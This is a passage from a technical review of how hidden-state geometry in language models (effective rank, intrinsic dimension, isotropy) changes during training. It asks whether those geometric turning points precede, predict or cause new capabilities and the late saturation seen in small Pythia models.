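They tested the link between attention and grammar by penalising attention between grammatically related words during training. The penalty prevented the specialised heads from forming, and the model then failed to develop the later grammatical ability. But they report TwoNN dimension only for the runs without the penalty. If the dimension still fell and recovered between steps 20,000 and 30,000 with the penalty in place, the turning points could not depend on those heads.

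A similar experiment is possible for induction. In a small model, Lee, Smith and colleagues gave repeated patterns extra weight just as the induction circuit began to form. This sped up the formation of induction heads much more than adding the weight earlier did. Measuring effective rank in such runs, with the warmup unchanged, would show whether its turning point shifts along with the formation of the heads.

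## Do the turning points announce new capabilities?

The induction circuit forms so early in Pythia's training that it is hard to separate in time from the surrounding geometric changes using the public checkpoints. When an ability appears later, there is more time for other changes to precede it, and several researchers report that the geometry of the hidden states does change first.

A geometric change and a new ability coincide if they appear at about the same time, and showing this requires closely spaced checkpoints. The geometric change precedes the ability if it consistently comes first, and showing this also requires fixed rules for dating both events. The geometry predicts the ability if it improves guesses about whether or when the ability will arrive, compared with guesses based only on the training step and the loss. Precedence doesn't guarantee this. Nearly all children get their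 first tooth before they learn to read, but knowing when the tooth came in doesn't help anyone predict when the child will read. Testing for prediction requires runs or tasks in which the ability arrives at different times, and some in which it never arrives.

### Effective rank on eight small tasks

Billa tested precedence most systematically, using six transformers with 405,000 to 151 million parameters. Each model learned eight tasks at once: copying, reversing and sorting short sequences, comparing two numbers, finding whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones, addition, modular arithmetic (finding a remainder) and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty, giving 144 combinations of model, task and level. Billa counted a task as acquired once accuracy reached 50 per cent and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row. The models acquired 142 of the 144,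 between steps 100 and 56,000. Both failures were in two-digit multiplication, and one of those runs had stopped early.

For each task, Billa computed effective rank from the last layer's hidden states on 200 examples. Effective rank fell sharply within the first 200 to 1,000 steps for every task in every model, then recovered. Its lowest value was about 2 for modular arithmetic at every model size, but rose with model size for multiplication. Billa suggests that modular arithmetic needs only two dimensions because remainders can be arranged around a circle. The timing makes this doubtful, since the models reached the minimum by step 1,000 and mostly learned the task thousands of steps later. The formula also doesn't subtract the mean, so a model that gives nearly the same final state to every prompt has an effective rank near 1 whatever the task.

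The collapse was stronger in later layers in all 32 combinations of task and model that Billa checked. Billa describes the collapse as spreading from the output towards the input, but comparing layers at one checkpoint doesn't show which collapsed first.

Billa tried to test causation by freezing one of the two layers in the smallest model for the first 1,000 steps, but the result was inconclusive. Freezing the output layer delayed learning three-digit addition from step 19,500 to 33,500, and freezing the input layer brought it forward to 11,500, but the pattern changed with another random seed. In the main experiment, the same model learned this task at step 7,500 with neither layer frozen, so the timing can vary by about as much without freezing.

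Billa also trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the next token of the answer from the hidden states. At the last checkpoint before acquisition, the probe scored well above the model on every task. However, the probe's score counts single tokens, while the model's score counts complete answers. This difference could explain much of the gap for addition. On two-digit addition in the smallest model, the probe was right on 75 per cent of tokens. If errors were independent, that would give 56 per cent of two-digit answers and 42 per cent of three-digit answers, and the model scored 43 per cent. The difference in scoring could not explain the gap for copying. In the 85-million-parameter model, the probe was right on 96 per cent of tokens, which by the same calculation would give 82 per cent of five-token answers. The model got only 26 per cent right, so its hidden states contained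 information that it was not yet using.

### What else would score 100 per cent

Billa calls a geometric change a precursor if it comes before acquisition. For the three tasks Billa classes as hard (addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication), effective rank at the middle difficulty level reached its lowest point before acquisition in all 54 cases, covering six models with three random seeds each.

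In the smallest model, Billa compared effective rank with four statistics based on gradients or on the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the weights). The last row of the table instead shows the same test applied to the end of the learning-rate warmup, using Billa's acquisition dates.

| Event | Hard tasks on which it came before acquisition |
|---|---|
| Lowest effective rank of hidden states | 8 of 8 |
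| Change in the loss's largest curvature | 8 of 8 |
| Change in the effective rank of the gradient covariance | 8 of 8 |
| Lowest effective rank of per-example gradients | 3 of 8 |
| Change in the local learning coefficient, a measure of the loss landscape's complexity | no distinct event |
| End of warmup, step 1,000 | 8 of 8 |

Billa prefers effective rank to the two other statistics with perfect scores because those two fluctuate a lot between checkpoints. That is a good practical reason, but the end of warmup isn't noisy at all, and it also precedes all 18 middle-level cases across the six models, the earliest of which is at step 2,600. Anything that happens in the first 1,000 steps of every run would do the same. Billa also classified tasks as easy or hard by how late the models acquired them, which makes the result nearly certain.

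The value of the floor is a little more informative than its timing. It separated easy tasks from hard ones in about 93 per cent of comparisons, but within either group it predicted the order of acquisition no better than chance. Billa concludes that effective rank can be used to predict whether a model will acquire a capability, but not when it will do so relative to others. Even the first claim is doubtful, because in the smallest model effective rank collapsed and recovered for multiplication as it did for everything else, yet the model never learned to multiply two-digit numbers.

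Billa's account of difficulty is more convincing. A lead is visible only when a task is hard relative to the model's capacity, because an easy task is already learned during the collapse. The same task can go from hard to easy as models grow. The simplest modular arithmetic took the smallest model 3,200 steps to learn and the largest only 900. So finding no lead on easy benchmarks does not rule one out for harder abilities. But the account explains when a lead is visible, and it would be equally true if the collapse had nothing to do with the task.

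### Logical deduction in Pythia

Billa then measured effective rank on seven sets of prompts in Pythia 160M, 410M and 2.8B. It fell by 50 to 90 per cent by steps 32 to 256, then partly recovered. Four of the sets had only 16 to 36 prompts, which limits how high the effective rank can go. Changes in effective rank did not precede new capabilities on any of the seven sets. Billa had expected this for tasks that are easy for models with 410 million parameters or more.

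To find a harder case, Billa screened seven more benchmarks and chose logical deduction, a set of puzzles about putting objects in order. Pythia-2.8B scored 0 per cent up to step 10,000, 24 per cent at step 50,000 and 50 per cent when training ended at step 143,000. Effective rank on these prompts reached its minimum at step 32 and had recovered by step 1,000. Billa reports that the recovery preceded the ability by roughly 49,000 steps.

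That figure seems to run from step 1,000 to step 50,000, when the model answered only about a quarter of the puzzles correctly. Under the 50 per cent standard used in the small-model experiments, the gap would be about 142,000 steps. The length of the gap therefore depends mostly on where one decides the ability begins. Billa also picked this benchmark because the ability emerged late, so an event in the first 1,000 steps was certain to come before it.

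In Pythia 410M, effective rank on the same prompts also bottomed out at step 32, at a similar value, and recovered by step 1,000. The model's accuracy peaked at 28 per cent and then fell to 4 per cent, so the recovery in rank was not a sign of a lasting new capability in this model.

### Three shifts in larger models

In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) looked for turning points much later in training. They followed two 7B models, OLMo-2 and an earlier OLMo, and LLM-jp, a Japanese and English model of similar size. Besides benchmark accuracy, they measured how well a model's activations predict human brain activity. Six people had watched films and television dramas in a brain scanner. The researchers fed written descriptions of the scenes to each checkpoint and fitted a linear model to predict the scans from the activations inside the feed-forward blocks. Brain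 alignment is their term for the accuracy of these predictions on held-out scenes. For OLMo-2, they also applied the nearest-neighbour estimator GRIDE to the activations.

| Training tokens | Brain alignment | Benchmark accuracy | Intrinsic dimension in OLMo-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 to 10 billion | rises sharply | rises sharply | rises with brain alignment |
| about 10 to 300 billion | falls | stagnates | falls with brain alignment |
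| above about 300 billion | rises slightly | rises sharply | follows brain alignment only partly |

The first rise in accuracy probably has little to do with knowledge. The benchmarks include MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and scoring requires the exact letter of the right option. A model that continues the prompt with anything else scores zero, while one that has learned to answer with a letter gets about 25 per cent by guessing. Nakagi and colleagues also interpret this stage as the point where models begin to follow the instructions. The knowledge these benchmarks are meant to test appears in the third stage, where intrinsic dimension matches the other curves least well.

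The results are evidence that changes in geometry and capability happen at the same time. Intrinsic dimension changes together with brain alignment in the first two stages, much as TriviaQA accuracy jumped during the contraction of effective rank in Li and colleagues' study. The long fall in dimension may be a precursor of the third stage, but it lasts for almost 300 billion tokens, so it doesn't indicate when the improvement will begin. The improvement is also hard to date because no OLMo-2 checkpoints were sampled between 302 and 629 billion tokens, around when it starts. Nakagi and colleagues concentrated on one late layer per model, chosen because it changed most between checkpoints, so other layers may show weaker shifts.

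Intrinsic dimension rises and then falls here too, in a model family where the earlier evidence for this pattern was only indirect. However, the curve isn't directly comparable with those for BLOOM and Pythia, because the vectors come from inside the feed-forward blocks and are averaged over the tokens of each description.

### Grokking

Small models sometimes memorise their training examples quickly and learn the general rule only much later, which researchers call grokking. Grokking is convenient for testing possible early signs of generalisation because the delay is long and some runs never generalise.

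*Less is More* trained two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 197, using 10 to 50 per cent of the 38,809 possible sums and five random seeds for each fraction. All the models soon got nearly every training example right. Those trained on 10 or 15 per cent of the sums did not generalise to the rest within 60,000 steps, while those trained on more did.

As with RoBERTa, the researchers applied TwoNN locally to last-layer hidden states and averaged the estimates, using only the training examples. This local dimension rose during the first few thousand steps in every group, then dropped in the models that generalised and stayed mostly flat in the others. It therefore distinguished the models that generalised from those that did not, which training accuracy could not have done.

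The drop in local dimension coincides with the start of the rise in validation accuracy, both in individual seeds and in the averages. It can therefore be used to detect the start of generalisation without held-out data, but it gives no advance warning, although *Less is More* describes it as predicting grokking. The two groups also had different amounts of training data, which could by itself affect local dimension. A cleaner comparison would use a single training fraction at which some seeds generalise and others don't.

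Other statistics do seem to give a warning. Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, tracked a different geometric measure of the hidden representations and raised an alarm when it reached 2.5 times its starting level. Over eight seeds, the alarm came 950 steps before generalisation, with a standard deviation of 250. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) uses a signal from the weights instead. In modular arithmetic, the curvature of the loss at right angles to the path of training rises 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation. This lead grows about 2.4-fold when generalisation takes twice as long.

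It is unclear how much of this carries over to language models, which have no long period of perfect training accuracy. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that nobody has shown that the quantitative results from grokking transfer to large-scale pretraining, but it lists cases outside grokking in which an internal change came before the change in performance. For example, attention circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was still on a plateau.

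### When does an ability arrive?

All these comparisons depend on the date assigned to the ability. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, gave a formula for the scoring effect that can make steady progress look abrupt. If a model gets each token right with probability *p* and an answer has *L* tokens, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

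as long as errors are roughly independent. Their evidence concerns models of different sizes, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints. Suppose *p* is 0.2 at step 1,000 and rises by 0.1 each time the number of steps doubles. Accuracy passes 50 per cent at step 8,000 for one-token answers, at about step 61,000 for three-token answers and at about step 144,000 for eight-token answers. A turning point at step 10,000 would come after the first arrival and long before the other two, although the underlying progress is the same.

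Small test sets have a similar effect. A model with a true accuracy of 2 per cent has a 59 per cent chance of getting none of 26 questions right, so it would seem to lack the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions for models of the GPT-3 family, even the smaller models did better than chance. Performance also improved smoothly with model size when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of benchmarks, more than 92 per cent of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and choosing the right option in multiple-choice questions.

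Billa repeated the test of whether effective rank reaches its low point before the model acquires a task, this time using a continuous score, the log-probability of the correct answer. The table shows how often this happened on the hard tasks, at all three difficulty levels, under different definitions of acquisition.

| Parameters | Log-probability halfway to its final value | Log-probability three quarters of the way | Accuracy of 50 per cent |
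|---|---|---|---|
| 405K | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.8M | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 7.4M | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| 25M | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| 85M | 22% | 78% | 89% |

By the halfway definition, the larger models had usually started to learn the task before effective rank reached its low point. Billa objects that accuracy is still between 0 and 15 per cent then, so the model can't do the task in any ordinary sense. That is a fair reason to date the ability by accuracy. But if much of the improvement in the answer's probability happens before the low point, the low point can hardly mark the beginning of learning. The last column also shows one case in which the low point didn't come first. This is probably one-digit multiplication, which the 85M model had learned by step 500.

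The date of the geometric event can depend just as much on how it is defined. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied 12 linguistic concepts, such as part of speech, in Pythia 410M and 1B. For each concept, they used a probe to find the directions that encode it in the hidden states, then measured how much of the loss gradient falls along those directions, compared with random directions and with a control task. The first peak in this measure came before the steepest improvement in the probe for 11 of the 12 concepts in the 410M model and 9 in the 1B model. However, about 45 per cent of the curves had more than one peak. When Wang and colleagues instead dated the event to the step by which half of the measure's total had accumulated, it came first for only four concepts in each model, at about the same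 time for five and later for three.

Wang and colleagues found clearer evidence that internal changes can precede changes in behaviour, though only for one ability in one training run. In Pythia 410M, the gradient measure for subject-verb agreement peaked around step 357, and the probe improved fastest around step 297. The model's preference for grammatical sentences improved fastest later, around step 1,414.

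Scoring doesn't explain every abrupt gain in ability, as the clusters of addition models in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* showed. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. On a prompt that requires continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between neighbouring checkpoints. The jump came at different steps in runs with the same settings, and in some of the smaller models it never came. Copying attention patterns from the checkpoint after the jump into the one before it gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability, so there are real events to predict.

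### A test of prediction

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) tested whether a measurement of a circuit could predict when a capability would appear. Effective rank still needs a test of this kind. In the study, 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in random seed learned an artificial language in which induction is useful. The induction ability arrived between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe raised an alarm in each run when a first-layer head's attention to the previous token passed a fixed level. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability, and the order of the alarms across runs closely matched the order in which the ability arrived (rank correlation 0.977).

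A rule based on the training loss alone ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. A high correlation is therefore not enough to show that a statistic predicts an ability in advance, because the statistic may change just as the ability appears. Some runs may also progress faster than others overall, in which case nearly any early milestone would correlate with nearly any later one.

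To guard against this, Howe trained models that could not acquire the ability, either because the text contained no repetition or because the model had only one layer. None of these 15 runs set off the alarm. Howe then fixed the rule and applied it to new runs. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step interval in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and 9 of 10 runs with a different language.

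Howe designed a language in which attention to the previous token is useful for a reason other than induction. The alarm then went off in all ten runs in which induction could not form. Also requiring an early sign of the behaviour removed these false alarms. In separate experiments on grokking, a label-free spectral statistic at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. In a follow-up that Howe had specified in advance, it raised false alarms and turned out to be responding largely to the experimental intervention. This is only one spectral statistic, but it shows that a long apparent warning can be misleading until it is tested on runs where the capability never forms.

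Loss may be harder to beat as a predictor of capabilities in large models than in Howe's small ones. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* reports rank correlations between loss and score of −0.80 to −0.996 on 12 benchmarks, for three models trained on the same data. The loss threshold for exam questions was about 2.2 at every model size, and it was the same for mathematical word problems. Engineers can extrapolate a loss curve, so they can already use such a threshold to forecast a capability well in advance.

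A fair test of whether effective rank predicts new abilities would start with perhaps twenty small language models trained on ordinary text, with the same settings but different seeds and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Researchers would use half of the seeds and half of the tasks to choose a rule, such as a fixed ratio between the step at which effective rank peaks and the step at which an ability appears. They would then use the rule to predict when abilities appear in the remaining seeds and tasks, using both accuracy and log-probability to determine when each ability appears. The errors should be smaller than those of predictions made equally far in advance from the loss alone. Researchers would also train a few models without the text that an ability depends on, to measure how often effective rank peaks at the predicted time even though the ability doesn't appear.

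## Does the geometry reflect learning or training settings?

Batch size, weight decay and the learning-rate schedule affect both how well a language model predicts text and the geometry of its hidden representations. If a better batch size lowered the loss and raised effective rank through separate mechanisms, loss and effective rank would be correlated across models even though neither influenced the other. To test whether one influences the other, researchers have to vary the settings deliberately, or change the geometry directly and measure whether performance changes.

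### Changing one setting at a time

Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 OLMo-style models under different training settings. The models came in six sizes, from 4 to 75 million parameters (not counting embeddings), with hidden states of 64 to 768 dimensions. Each size had 18 runs, one for each combination of settings. The basic recipe used 8 billion tokens of the Pile, batches of 32 sequences and a weight decay of 0.1. After training, they computed the effective rank of each model's unembedding matrix from its singular values and expressed it as a percentage of the maximum possible.

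Models with a higher effective rank tended to have a lower loss, but there were many exceptions. Effective rank ranged from 40 to 80 per cent among the 28M models with a loss near 5, and from 10 to 80 per cent among the 4M models with a loss around 6.5.

| Change in settings | Effective rank of the unembedding matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size from 32 to 512 | rises, mostly in small models | falls, then rises |
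| Weight decay from 0.01 to 0.5 | rises | smallest models do best with weak decay, larger ones with more |
| Higher peak learning rate | changes little | falls in small models, rises in large ones |
| Learning rate ends at 10 per cent of its peak, not near zero | rises somewhat | rises |
| More tokens, with larger batches | rises | falls |

Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that frequent tokens dominate the gradients in small batches and push the rows of the matrix in similar directions. A simpler possible explanation is that the large-batch models have a high rank partly because they had fewer steps to move away from their random initialization. A randomly initialized matrix has nearly equal singular values, so its effective rank starts close to 100 per cent. With the number of tokens fixed at 8 billion, a batch size of 32 gives about 122,000 training steps, while a batch size of 512 gives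 only 7,600.

The number of steps can't be the whole explanation, though. The models trained on 128 billion tokens used batches of 512 and so took as many steps as the basic recipe, yet they ended with a higher effective rank. But batch size and the amount of text rose together, so this comparison doesn't show that more text raises effective rank.

### Does effective rank add anything to the settings?

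The next table gives each measure's rank correlation with the loss on text like the training data. A negative correlation means that higher values of the measure go with lower loss.

| Measure | No adjustment | Adjusted for model size and tokens | Adjusted for all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, unembedding matrix | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.13 |
| Mean cosine, unembedding matrix | 0.60 | 0.23 | −0.17 |
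| Effective rank, final hidden states | 0.77 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Mean cosine, final hidden states | 0.39 | −0.17 | −0.03 |

Most of the correlation disappears in the last column. The values depend on the method. Another table in the same paper gives −0.26 instead of −0.13 for the unembedding matrix, and adjusting for size and tokens with a standard scaling law instead of a linear regression leaves that matrix's correlation at −0.72. But when Kulkarni and colleagues added effective rank to a formula that already included model size, computation and tokens, the formula did not predict the loss of held-out models any better.

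Weak correlations after adjustment don't prove that effective rank has no influence on the loss. Suppose stronger weight decay lowered the loss only because it raised effective rank. Among models with the same weight decay, effective rank would hardly vary, so its correlation with the loss could vanish even though it was the cause. There is more convincing evidence from settings that changed rank and loss differently. Beyond the best batch size, larger batches kept the rank high while the loss got worse, and some 4M models with weak weight decay had a very low rank and a good loss.

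The conclusion is also less certain for larger models. In the 75M group, the correlation adjusted for the other settings was −0.48 and statistically significant, while in the five smaller groups it lay between −0.26 and 0.02. With 18 runs per group, this difference could be due to chance. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that the batches were more often too large for the small models, which would weaken the correlation in those groups.

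Collapse of the unembedding matrix did predict which models lost the most performance when the researchers quantised the weights (stored them at lower precision). The performance of the 4M models with weak weight decay went from good to very poor. Effective rank did not reliably predict how well a model learned Python code in fine-tuning, or how much of its original text it forgot.

### Weights and hidden states

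Most of these results concern the weights of the unembedding matrix, while the three phases that Li and colleagues describe concern hidden states. Across the 108 models, the effective rank of the final hidden states was higher than that of the unembedding matrix, varied much less, and barely changed with batch size. Strong weight decay raised the effective rank of both, but ending the run at a higher learning rate raised it for the matrix and lowered it for the hidden states. Kulkarni and colleagues conclude that the two should not be used interchangeably.

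Low rank can even be associated with opposite practical effects in the two places. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino found that the model they first trained on logical derivations, whose hidden states had an unusually low effective rank, was the easiest to compress. When they removed 40 per cent of its weights, its average accuracy on small tasks fell by 14 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the model that started from random weights. The results don't conflict, because removing weights is a different operation from storing them less precisely, but they do show that it is too broad to say low rank makes models fragile.

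The logic experiment also shows that geometry doesn't depend on the optimiser settings alone, because the runs differed only in what the models had learned beforehand. Switching from one ordinary text dataset to another made much less difference to the unembedding matrix. Kulkarni and colleagues measured an effective rank of 74.4 per cent for a 28M model trained on the Pile and 75.0 per cent for one trained on C4, a large collection of web text.

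Apart from one test of late training, the 108 models only allow comparisons between finished runs. A final effective rank of 60 per cent could follow either a steady decline or a fall, then a rise and another fall, so it doesn't show whether a larger batch delays a peak, raises it or removes it. It is also unclear how far the results extend to models with billions of parameters, because batch size already made little difference to the matrix in the larger of the 108 models.

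Checkpoints from runs with different batch sizes could help show whether a turning point in the geometry reflects a stage of learning or the training schedule. If it reflects a stage of learning, the runs should reach it at about the same loss, even if they take different numbers of steps. If the schedule causes it, it should occur at the same point in the schedule in each run, while the loss at that point varies.

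### Why some small models get worse

Saturation offers a sharper test, because performance and geometry change together late in training. In the smaller Pythia models, the loss reaches a minimum and then rises. Between its best checkpoint and its last, Pythia-160M went from 79.6 to 73.4 per cent on the science questions of SciQ. Godey and colleagues blame a narrow output layer. The scores for every token in every context form a large matrix *L*, which is the product of the hidden states *H* and the unembedding matrix *W*:

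$$L = H W^{\top}, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(L) \le d$$

Here *d* is the width of the hidden states. If the true distribution of next words needs many more than *d* independent directions, no choice of weights can match it exactly.

Godey and colleagues estimated how many directions are needed to model language by counting which tokens follow each four-token phrase. About 1,000 to 2,000 directions were enough to halve the error in approximating these counts, but the error became negligible only at 10,000 to 15,000. They also froze several pretrained models and trained new output layers of limited rank on their hidden states. Performance got noticeably worse below a rank of about 1,000, regardless of model size. In the small Pythia models, the singular values of the unembedding matrix became almost equal during training, then one suddenly became much larger than the rest at about the time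 the loss rose.

The argument explains why a narrow model can't become very good, but not why it becomes worse than it was. The best checkpoint has the same width as the final one, so the limit on rank would have allowed the model to keep its best performance, and something else must have caused the decline.

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, examine how much of the gradient passes back through the output layer. The error signal at the output has one number for every vocabulary item, but only the part that lies in the *d* directions of the unembedding matrix reaches the rest of the network. In trained models from five families, the signal lost 95 to 99 per cent of its norm at this step. They also trained eight models with 2 billion parameters and the same 4,096-dimensional layers, and limited the rank of the output matrix to values from 32 to 4,096. A higher rank always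 gave a lower loss. The highest-rank model needed 700 million tokens to match the loss that the lowest-rank model reached after 11 billion.

This is good evidence that a severely limited output layer slows learning. However, the limit affects both what the model can express and what gradient it receives. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated these effects in small models by reducing only the rank of the gradient sent back to the earlier layers, leaving the scores and the output layer's own update unchanged. The loss rose across five pairs of runs, so the removed gradient directions matter. Murugan adds that this doesn't show that the ordinary output layer is harmful, and that the part of the signal that never reaches the earlier layers still helps train the output layer.

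Neither study explains a late reversal, because the models with limited rank showed a lasting gap in loss and the fraction of the gradient lost in OLMo-2 1B stayed nearly constant throughout training.

*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) examines the matrices through which attention and feed-forward blocks write to the residual stream. In small Pythia models, the effective rank of these matrices kept falling as a share of the available dimensions, while in larger models it settled early. The blocks' outputs also approached their final state more slowly in small models. After 20 per cent of training, their similarity to that state was about 0.5 in the 70M and 160M models, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 in the 2.8B model.

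Diehl Martinez and colleagues call the link between rank and slow convergence purely correlational. Any causation could also run partly in the other direction. If saturation changes a small model abruptly near the end of training, all its earlier checkpoints will look unlike the last one, so its layers will seem slow to converge.

### The 14M counterexamples

Kulkarni and colleagues tested the explanation by training a 14M OLMo model with Pythia-14M's configuration. The only architectural difference they report is that their model runs its attention and feed-forward blocks in sequence instead of in parallel. They also trained a version on less text with smaller batches.

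| Run | Effective rank of the unembedding matrix | Loss late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | drops abruptly | gets worse |
| OLMo-14M, same configuration | does not collapse | does not get worse |
| OLMo-14M, 8 billion tokens, batch size 32 | falls gradually to a low level | does not get worse |

The last run shows that a low effective rank is not enough to cause saturation. It used far less text than Pythia-14M, but its batches were so small that it took about 122,000 steps, not many fewer than Pythia's 143,000. The matched run shows that a narrow output layer isn't enough either, since both models have the same width.

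Kulkarni and colleagues go further and describe low effective rank as neither necessary nor sufficient to explain saturation. Their runs don't show that it is unnecessary. The only model that got worse was also the only one whose rank dropped abruptly, so a sudden drop could still be necessary. They point out that the abruptness may matter more than the level the rank reaches, and suggest Pythia's parallel blocks and the much larger top singular value of its unembedding matrix as possible causes. One instability could cause both the sudden drop and the higher loss.

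Saturation is a repeatable feature of the Pythia recipe at small sizes, not the result of an unlucky random seed. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more runs for each of five Pythia sizes from 14M to 410M, with new initial weights and a new arrangement of the training text. Accuracy dropped between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except 410M, with the largest drops in the smallest models. The matched OLMo run suggests that a fairly small change to the recipe can remove saturation.

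### Making vectors more or less isotropic

Some researchers change the geometry directly by adding a penalty to the loss. In *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers*, Ding, Martinkus and colleagues (2021) compared three ways of making a model more isotropic while fine-tuning it for language understanding, translation or summarisation. None brought consistent gains. A penalty on the cosines between output vectors had little effect on isotropy or performance. A penalty that forced the singular values of the output matrix to fall off slowly made it almost perfectly isotropic, but the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, fell from 26.2 to 22.9 for English to Romanian and from 22.8 to 16.3 for German to English.

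On some of the language tasks, models trained with the same penalty gave the same answer to every question. This suggests that the penalty disrupted training in general, so the lower scores are only weak evidence that isotropy itself is harmful.

Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, used a penalty that can push in either direction:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda\,(1 - \text{IsoScore}^{\star})$$

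IsoScore* is 1 when the variance of the hidden states is equal along all principal directions and 0 when it lies along only one. A positive λ makes the states more isotropic, and a negative λ makes them less so. The researchers fine-tuned BERT and two related models on nine tasks, with five random seeds each. Results tended to improve when the states were made less isotropic and worsen when they were made more isotropic. The TwoNN dimension was higher when the states were more isotropic.

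The gains were mostly below one percentage point. BERT's score on a reading-comprehension task rose from 87.0 to 87.8, for example, while one of the smaller models got worse on a question-answering task. Rudman and Eickhoff chose the best of several penalty strengths for each task, which favours the method over an ordinary model with no such setting to tune. The trend across positive and negative strengths is better evidence than the best scores, but it may apply only to fine-tuning, where a model trains for few steps and often sorts texts into a few classes.

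Pretraining may be different. In *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) penalised small angles between the hidden states of tokens in the same text. Using the penalty throughout pretraining raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.17 points. They also found that in Olmo 3 7B, the tendency of hidden states to become more alike from layer to layer was strongest at initialisation and weakened during training.

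The penalties act on different properties, so these results are less contradictory than they look. Subtracting a shared vector lowers the mean cosine but leaves the covariance spectrum unchanged. Rudman and Eickhoff's penalty acts on that spectrum, while the one Liu and colleagues used acts on angles. Liu and colleagues also found that small models trained to imitate a much larger one did not acquire its more spread-out states, so improving a model's predictions doesn't automatically produce that geometry. A gain from a penalty doesn't prove that the new geometry caused it, because the penalty changes every weight update.

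Together, these experiments don't support a general rule that higher or lower dimensionality is better. They also don't test the turning points. Adding one of these penalties just before effective rank usually peaks, and then measuring when abilities appear, would test those points more directly than another comparison of finished models.

### How large must a difference be?

PolyPythias has ten runs per model size, so it can be used to estimate how much the timing of events in training varies by chance. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their norm and singular values. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which divided each run into a fixed number of states, in this case five. The table shows when the second boundary between states occurred. The last column is 2.8 standard deviations, which is roughly how far apart two single runs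 would have to be before chance became an unlikely explanation (the difference between two runs varies √2 times as much as one run does).

| Model size | Average step of second boundary | Standard deviation across seeds | Difference needed between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 38,000 | 3,500 | 10,000 |
| 31M | 42,000 | 2,600 | 7,000 |
| 70M | 28,000 | 3,100 | 9,000 |
| 160M | 18,000 | 800 | 2,000 |
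| 410M | 35,000 | 24,100 | 68,000 |

At 160M, a delay of 3,000 steps after a change in weight decay would be worth investigating. At 410M, comparing one run per setting could show almost nothing, even though the figures exclude two outlier runs with loss spikes. Five runs per setting would lower the 410M threshold to about 30,000 steps.

These numbers come from weights, so they are only a rough guide to hidden states. The method also finds four boundaries whether or not training has distinct stages. In the 14M model, the boundaries fall near steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000. Apart from the first, they are almost evenly spaced, as one would expect if the method had divided a gradual change into pieces.

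The same problem affects the size of a change. The two- to threefold expansion that Li and colleagues found in several models is unlikely to be due to chance. Kim's cutoff of a 10 per cent fall, which separated Pythia from BLOOM, is harder to judge without repeated runs. Measuring effective rank on the public PolyPythias checkpoints would show how much its level and the timing of its changes normally vary between runs.

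Repeating training with different seeds can't rule out the training schedule as a cause, because all fifty runs share it. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers for grammar and meaning on the hidden states and measured how far the classifiers' directions turned between checkpoints. The directions turned most around step 2,000, near the end of warmup, and then slowed roughly in line with the learning rate. The schedule therefore seems to influence how fast the representations change.

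The random seed also matters more at some stages of training than at others. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seed. After an initial stage of near-uniform predictions, the models quickly converged, then quickly diverged. Larger models slowly converged again later, but smaller ones never did. The variation between seeds at the final checkpoint may therefore be a poor estimate of the variation at an early turning point.

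The fairest comparison between two settings trains several seeds of the same model on the same text and measures the same vectors with the same formula at every checkpoint. The position in the learning-rate schedule also matters, because the final learning rate alone can change the effective rank of both the weights and the hidden states. A checkpoint taken 8 billion tokens into a 128-billion-token run still has a high learning rate, while a finished 8-billion-token run has a low one. Pythia and OLMo differ in text, normalisation, schedule and layer design, so a difference between their curves can suggest a cause but can't identify it.
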